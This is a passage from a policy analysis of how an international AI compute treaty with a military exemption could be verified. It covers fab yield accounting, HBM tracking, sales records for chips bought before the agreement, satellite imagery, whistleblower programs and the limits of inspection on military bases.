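If the fab secretly made 1,000 more two-die chips, it would be 2,000 dies short. It might then report those dies as rejects, so the scrap count matters for both versions.

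A second check is to track high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 950DT in Epoch AI's model needs four stacks of HBM, so 1,000 hidden chips would need 4,000 stacks. Notes to the earlier draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It suggest recognizing AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM. That approach could miss the 950PR, which exceeds the invented speed cap but probably contains no HBM. A few thousand missing stacks will also become easier to hide as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 in 2026.

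Makers can also cap a finished die by permanently disabling some of its circuits. This is cheap and lets them sell dies with a few defects as slower chips instead of scrapping them. But it makes dies harder to account for, because a die can fail as an uncapped chip and pass as a capped one. A dishonest fab could report flawless dies as partly defective, leave the extra circuits intact and send them to the army as capped chips.

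The cleanest solution is to give the capped chip its own, smaller die. Inspectors could tell the two dies apart by measuring them, and a plant that made only the small die would be in violation if it held a single large one, whatever its yield. The maker would have to pay for another design and could no longer move dies from one product to the other when demand changed. Since 100,000 chips is a small order for a fab, the cost per chip would be high unless civilians bought the capped version too, and civilian sales would bring back the random draw.

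### Trade and defense secrets

Fab owners would object that inspectors could steal their trade secrets. The process settings that raise yield are among a chipmaker's most valuable knowledge, and competitors could learn about its costs from the yield itself. SMIC would have a further objection, because the United States restricts its access to chipmaking equipment to hold back its output. US officials could use accurate yield figures to judge how well the restrictions were working and where to tighten them.

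Inspectors do not need to know how a fab's machines are set. They can count the wafers going in and the chips and rejects coming out. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors at the gates of the missile plants were not allowed inside. The same arrangement at a fab would protect its process, though inspectors would occasionally have to go inside to look for undeclared machines. A defense production line could have the lighter checks that the draft allows at sensitive data centers.

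The yield is harder to keep secret, because anyone who knows the number of working dies and the number of rejects can calculate it. The fab could store its scrap and have inspectors count it once a year, which would reveal only the average yield for that year. But missing dies could then go unnoticed for up to a year, far longer than 1,000 H100s would need for the prohibited training run.

Nuclear arms control disclosures are only a partial precedent, because the nuclear powers were not using them to cut off each other's supply of machine tools. A complete Chinese declaration would list machines that reached Huawei through shell companies and third countries, and American prosecutors could use it to find the sellers. China would therefore have a strong reason to omit those machines even if it meant to keep the agreement, and a Verifier that later found one could not tell whether China had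 omitted it to protect a supplier or to hide chip production for the army. The United States might have to promise not to use the declarations to enforce its export controls.

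## Sales records, imagery and intelligence on chips made before the agreement

Factory monitoring begins when an agreement takes effect, and by then millions of uncapped chips will already be in use. Their makers sold most of them openly, so outsiders can estimate the total fairly well. Outsiders know much less about where particular chips are, and almost nothing about how many belong to militaries.

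### The stock and its owners

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That figure is already out of date. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a later Epoch AI estimate that the 60 or so largest sites running or under construction in July came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is a rough figure, partly because some of those sites were unfinished. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the January figure would have reached only about 27 million by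 July.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself.

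If the total is 44 million, China has roughly 4.4 million H100-equivalents. That number is less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

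There appears to be no public count of the AI chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies hold. Epoch AI has no category for them, and its rules would count them under various other owners. It assigns rented computing to the cloud company that provides it, so chips that an intelligence agency uses in a classified cloud would count as the cloud company's. It puts the US national laboratories in a group called "Other", along with dozens of smaller cloud companies. Its "China" group covers sales to companies based there and does not list the state separately. A baseline declaration might therefore be the first count of military chips that a rival had seen, and the Verifier would have no earlier figure to compare it with.

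### Rebuilding the record

The Verifier can compare what manufacturers sold with what owners say they have. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare them. They think that even classified programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

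One proposal would protect commercial secrets by having foreign inspectors check samples of the sales data instead of all of it. Sampling would catch a maker whose books were generally unreliable. But if the army had bought 1,000 H100s in a single order, a 1 percent sample of orders would have only a 1 percent chance of including it, so a Verifier worried about the military would need the full records.

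Sales records may not show who ends up using the chips. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes can be a server maker rather than the final user. The server maker's books should show the next buyer, but that buyer may be a front. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two companies changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. An army could similarly use a domestic contractor to hide its purchases.

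Chips that a company designs for itself are harder to trace through sales records. About three quarters of Google's computing comes from its own chips, known as TPUs, which it gets through Broadcom. Broadcom's records show how many TPUs it shipped, but only Google's show which buildings they went to. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. A 5 percent error in that quarter's figures would equal 100,000 H100s.

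Customs data can provide a rough check on the national totals. The standard product codes group all processors, memory and computer assemblies together, as the World Trade Atlas notes, so analysts have to infer how many AI chips a shipment contained. Customs data also omits chips that a country makes and uses at home.

The last gap is in the coverage of older chips. Epoch AI's estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. The missing earlier years hardly matter for a study of world totals, but an army may still have chips it bought then.

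Owners would declare their largest clusters first. In Scher and colleagues' plan, authorities start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest, down to 16, could take two years. This order makes sense for civilian data centers, because large clusters are the most dangerous, are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. But a state that wanted to keep a military reserve would have moved it before the first day, as the Soviet Union moved its tanks before signing the treaty that limited them. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to begin tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and gathering intelligence on each other's, before an agreement exists.

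### Will new chips swamp the old ones?

Some of this effort would be unnecessary if growth in the world's computing soon made old chips unimportant. According to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's computing even if chips never wore out. If the total keeps growing 3.3 times a year, the chips that exist when an agreement begins will be 30 percent of it after one year and 9 percent after two. The largest AI data center in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. By Epoch AI's count, the record has doubled about every seven months since then, which would put it near 1.4 million today.

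This argument fits poorly with the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues set its limits as amounts of computing, not as shares of the world's total, so a hidden stock could still exceed them even after shrinking to a tiny share. They also warn that suspicion could cause the agreement to collapse unless the United States and China can each check that the other has declared all its computing. A voluntary register would hardly provide that confidence. Their plan makes reporting mandatory and has other states check the reports.

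The growth argument also assumes that production will keep rising, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let its council limit production. And it compares the hidden chips with the wrong total. New uncapped chips would go to monitored sites, where nobody could use them for prohibited training, so it is fairer to compare the hidden chips with other computing that nobody inspects. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would have four times the capacity of the entire hypothetical defense pool.

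Suppose a state hides exactly that number of chips and runs them continuously. Meta published one of the few detailed records of how often such chips fail, from a 54-day stretch of training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times, and faulty GPU memory 72 times. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9 percent a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since technicians can return some chips to service.

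The table assumes that the hidden stock shrinks by 9 percent a year. The third column shows the cost, measured in H100s, of new hardware that would match the surviving chips. It uses an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. The last column instead assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, and shows how many H100s would be needed to do the same work with the first year's algorithms.

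| Years after hiding | Chips still working | Equal in cost to this many at the start | Equal in results to this many at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 91,000 | 70,000 | 273,000 |
| 2 | 82,800 | 49,000 | 745,000 |
| 3 | 75,400 | 34,300 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 68,600 | 24,000 | 5.6 million |
| 5 | 62,400 | 16,800 | 15 million |

After five years the stock has lost more than a third of its chips and five sixths of its economic value, yet it can train a far more capable model than when it was new. The two sides of the dispute mostly look at different columns. A government that fears falling behind a rival will care about economic value (third column), since the rival's competitors have better chips and the same algorithms, while one that fears any system above a certain capability will care about how capable a model the stock can train (fourth column).

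The chips' age has almost no effect on whether they could exceed the fixed limit in the draft treaty. At the start, 100,000 H100s would need just under three hours for the prohibited training run, and the 62,400 still working five years later would need about four and a half hours.

Old chips fall behind newer ones faster at some kinds of work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A hidden stock would therefore be less useful for running many agents than its raw speed suggests. A state could slow the wear on its chips by keeping most of them switched off until it needed them.

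### Uncapped chips the military already has

An honest army will also own uncapped chips when the agreement begins, and it will have to do something with them. Suppose it declares 10,000 H100s.

Moving the chips to monitored civilian sites is quick and wastes none of them. Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work, so the army would keep its hardware but lose privacy. If the chips are already in a large data center, the army could leave them there and let inspectors in. It would probably refuse if it also did classified work in that building.

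An exchange for capped chips is easier for the army to accept. An H100 is about four times as fast as the hypothetical capped chip, so the army would need roughly 40,000 capped chips to keep the same total speed. Those would take months to make, and they would do some jobs less well, because the cap limits links and memory to make chips worse at training. Scher and colleagues suggest paying civilian owners to bring in their chips. The same offer to an army would at least reward it for declaring its chips.

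An advantage of retrofitted limits is that the army would keep the chips it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one that might need only small changes to existing equipment. Technicians would connect perhaps 128 chips to one another with fast links, and connect the group to everything else with a very slow one. The group could still run finished models, but it could not usefully join a larger training run. However, 128 H100s working alone could finish the prohibited run in about three months, and inspectors would need continuing access to check that nobody had added a cable. Baker and colleagues note that designers could also fit monitoring devices to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. These devices check what a chip is doing, which the exemption is meant to keep private.

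Destroying a chip rules out any later use, provided that inspectors watch the destruction and match each chip to the register. Replacing 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, a 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use in a similar calculation.

Both sides would be safer if the chips were sealed in storage on the first day and released in batches for exchange, removal or destruction as capped chips arrive. The army might prefer a temporary allowance to keep the chips for, say, two years while it waits. But 10,000 H100s could complete the prohibited run in little more than a day, so an uninspected allowance of any useful size would defeat the agreement's purpose from the start. Sealing the chips would leave the army short of computing power until the replacements arrive, which gives it a reason to speed up the exchange but also to under-declare its chips.

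### Chips before buildings

If an army does under-declare its chips, the Verifier could look for the missing chips or for the building that houses them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, for three reasons. The first is that a state can probably hide the buildings. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A hidden stock of 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts at a single site, but if the chips could train together at a distance, the state could split them among 20 sites that each need about 6 megawatts. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so any of them could hold one of these smaller clusters.

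Their second reason is that the agreement regulates AI chips, and most data centers had none. In 2024 more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to work other than AI, though that share has probably fallen since. A rule that made states declare every medium-sized data center would also cover those that run classified networks, and governments would resist it for reasons unrelated to AI. Finally, they point out that fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so inspectors could track each chip from the time it is made.

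This last argument is the strongest, but it doesn't apply to chips that left the factory years ago. For those, the Verifier has only the sales records described above. In any case, Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both and relying more on chips.

Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be for checking another state at different cluster sizes. The table gives their ratings for three sizes, and its last column adds what would change at a military site.

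| Method | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s | At a military base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Purchases may be classified or go through contractors |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat | No use | A building full of capped chips looks the same |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | No use | No use | The base may generate its own electricity |
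| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | The exemption keeps inspectors out |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Staff may not talk to foreigners |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Few people know, and the penalties are severe |

### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much ordinary commercial satellite images show about two known sites. The first was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, about the size needed to run a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the frame was still going up in August. Khazna had first said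 it would open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later said the initial phase would open in December 2026.

The second was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, built by the AI company xAI. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Outsiders caught this breach by counting turbines and comparing the total with the permit, but they can't count chips from the air because chips are kept indoors.

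Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then estimate its computing capacity from that power. For Colossus, Epoch AI's method gave between 200 and 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. At 6 megawatts for every 5,000 H100s, the difference between the low and high estimates is equivalent to about 250,000 chips. An inspector can use such an estimate to catch a large lie about a declared site, but not to detect the addition of 1,000 chips.

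The analysts had an advantage in both cases because they already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that this kind of imagery is good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or tracking what happens inside finished ones. Its guide covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones in existing buildings may lack the usual signs. Early pictures remain useful after construction because they can show the foundations and floor plan before the roof goes on. A Verifier that had archived them could later check a building for rooms that the state had left out of its drawings.

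Power lines could also reveal a secret site, since one using hundreds of megawatts would need large transmission lines. Scher and colleagues note that digging a trench to bury them would be visible too. They propose inspecting places that use as much electricity as a data center for other reasons, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers. A secret site would become somewhat easier to find as its chips aged. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after five years a hidden stock would need about ten times as much electricity as new chips doing the same work.

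Equipment purchases can reveal data centers that don't show up in imagery. A data center needs cooling units, transformers and backup generators as well as chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing suppliers' records and companies' accounts with the declared sites. In their example, a state puts its data center under water to hide it from satellites. It might then have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, and that firm's staff could also expose it.

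### People who know

Baker and colleagues rank verification methods by whether a determined cheat could get around them. They identify six primary layers and think each could be enough alone if states developed it fully. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to read the data that chips exchange and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They treat fifteen further methods, including satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspected data centers, only as supplements because each covers too little or a cheat could clearly evade it.

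The ranking looks different for chips that a state hid before the agreement. Nobody will attach a monitoring device to a chip they are hiding, and the security features in existing chips are probably too weak. Baker and colleagues' technical layers rely partly on a chain of custody to rule out secret clusters. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips would be a challenge for this, though inspectors might establish the past locations and owners of many. That leaves the three methods that depend on people.

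A whistleblower program would work best with the Prover's consent. Employees would see some of their employer's declarations in confidence so that they could recognize false ones. They would also meet the Verifier's staff regularly in person, so that no whistleblower would be exposed by asking for a meeting. The program could pay rewards and accept anonymous reports. Scher and colleagues also propose asylum, citing US laws that allowed in up to 100 defectors a year during the Cold War and up to 750 Soviet weapons scientists after it. They worry that payment might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

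The odds of a leak depend on how many people know. Baker and colleagues found that developers credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini. A secret training project of that size would be hard to hide, but it could shrink because AI can take over more of the engineering. A state that only wants to store 1,000 chips for later needs just a locked room and a few people, who may not know what they are storing.

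Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, since a large group has trouble keeping a lie consistent. The most useful people to question may be those outside the secret program, such as the salesman who took the order or the contractor who installed the cooling. But staff who expect questions can prepare, and Baker and colleagues call the reliability of all three methods unclear. That makes the "very useful" rating Scher and colleagues gave whistleblowers for foreign inspectors look generous. They rated whistleblowers only somewhat useful to a government checking its own country, and the higher rating seems to reflect how little else foreign inspectors would have.

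National intelligence agencies can work without the consent of the country they are monitoring, and in nuclear cases they supplied most of the tips about secret sites. The draft treaty would protect some of their work by forbidding states to interfere with each other's satellites. It would also set up an office to receive intelligence from all sides in confidence. An agency may still hold back its best evidence to protect a source, and a third country cannot easily check one rival's accusation against another.

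### Behind the fence

Nearly all of these methods work less well on a military base, and the exemption weakens them further. In a country with no exempted pool, any large unexplained data center is suspicious. Once the pool exists, an army can have 40 lawful buildings full of servers, each with guards, cooling equipment and a heavy power supply. Adding 1,000 H100s to one of them would take about 1.2 megawatts, and if the base has its own generators, no utility company would notice the increase. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

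Soldiers and cleared contractors are also harder to reach. They have agreed to keep secrets, face prison if they disclose them, and may believe that a hidden reserve protects their country. Most bases would not allow regular meetings between staff and foreign officials, which Baker and colleagues consider important for whistleblowing. Meetings with staff at chipmakers, server makers and cooling suppliers would be more realistic, because those companies would already be under inspection for their civilian work.

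Even with a good tip, the Verifier may not be able to inspect in time. The draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself, and it allows a demand for inspection only after that. Scher and colleagues chose these deadlines to be fast by treaty standards, and they are probably fast enough for a building with 100,000 chips, but an army could load 1,000 onto a truck on the first night. An agreement with a defense exemption would need a way to freeze traffic at the gates as soon as an accusation arrived, with inspectors outside the fence to check what left.
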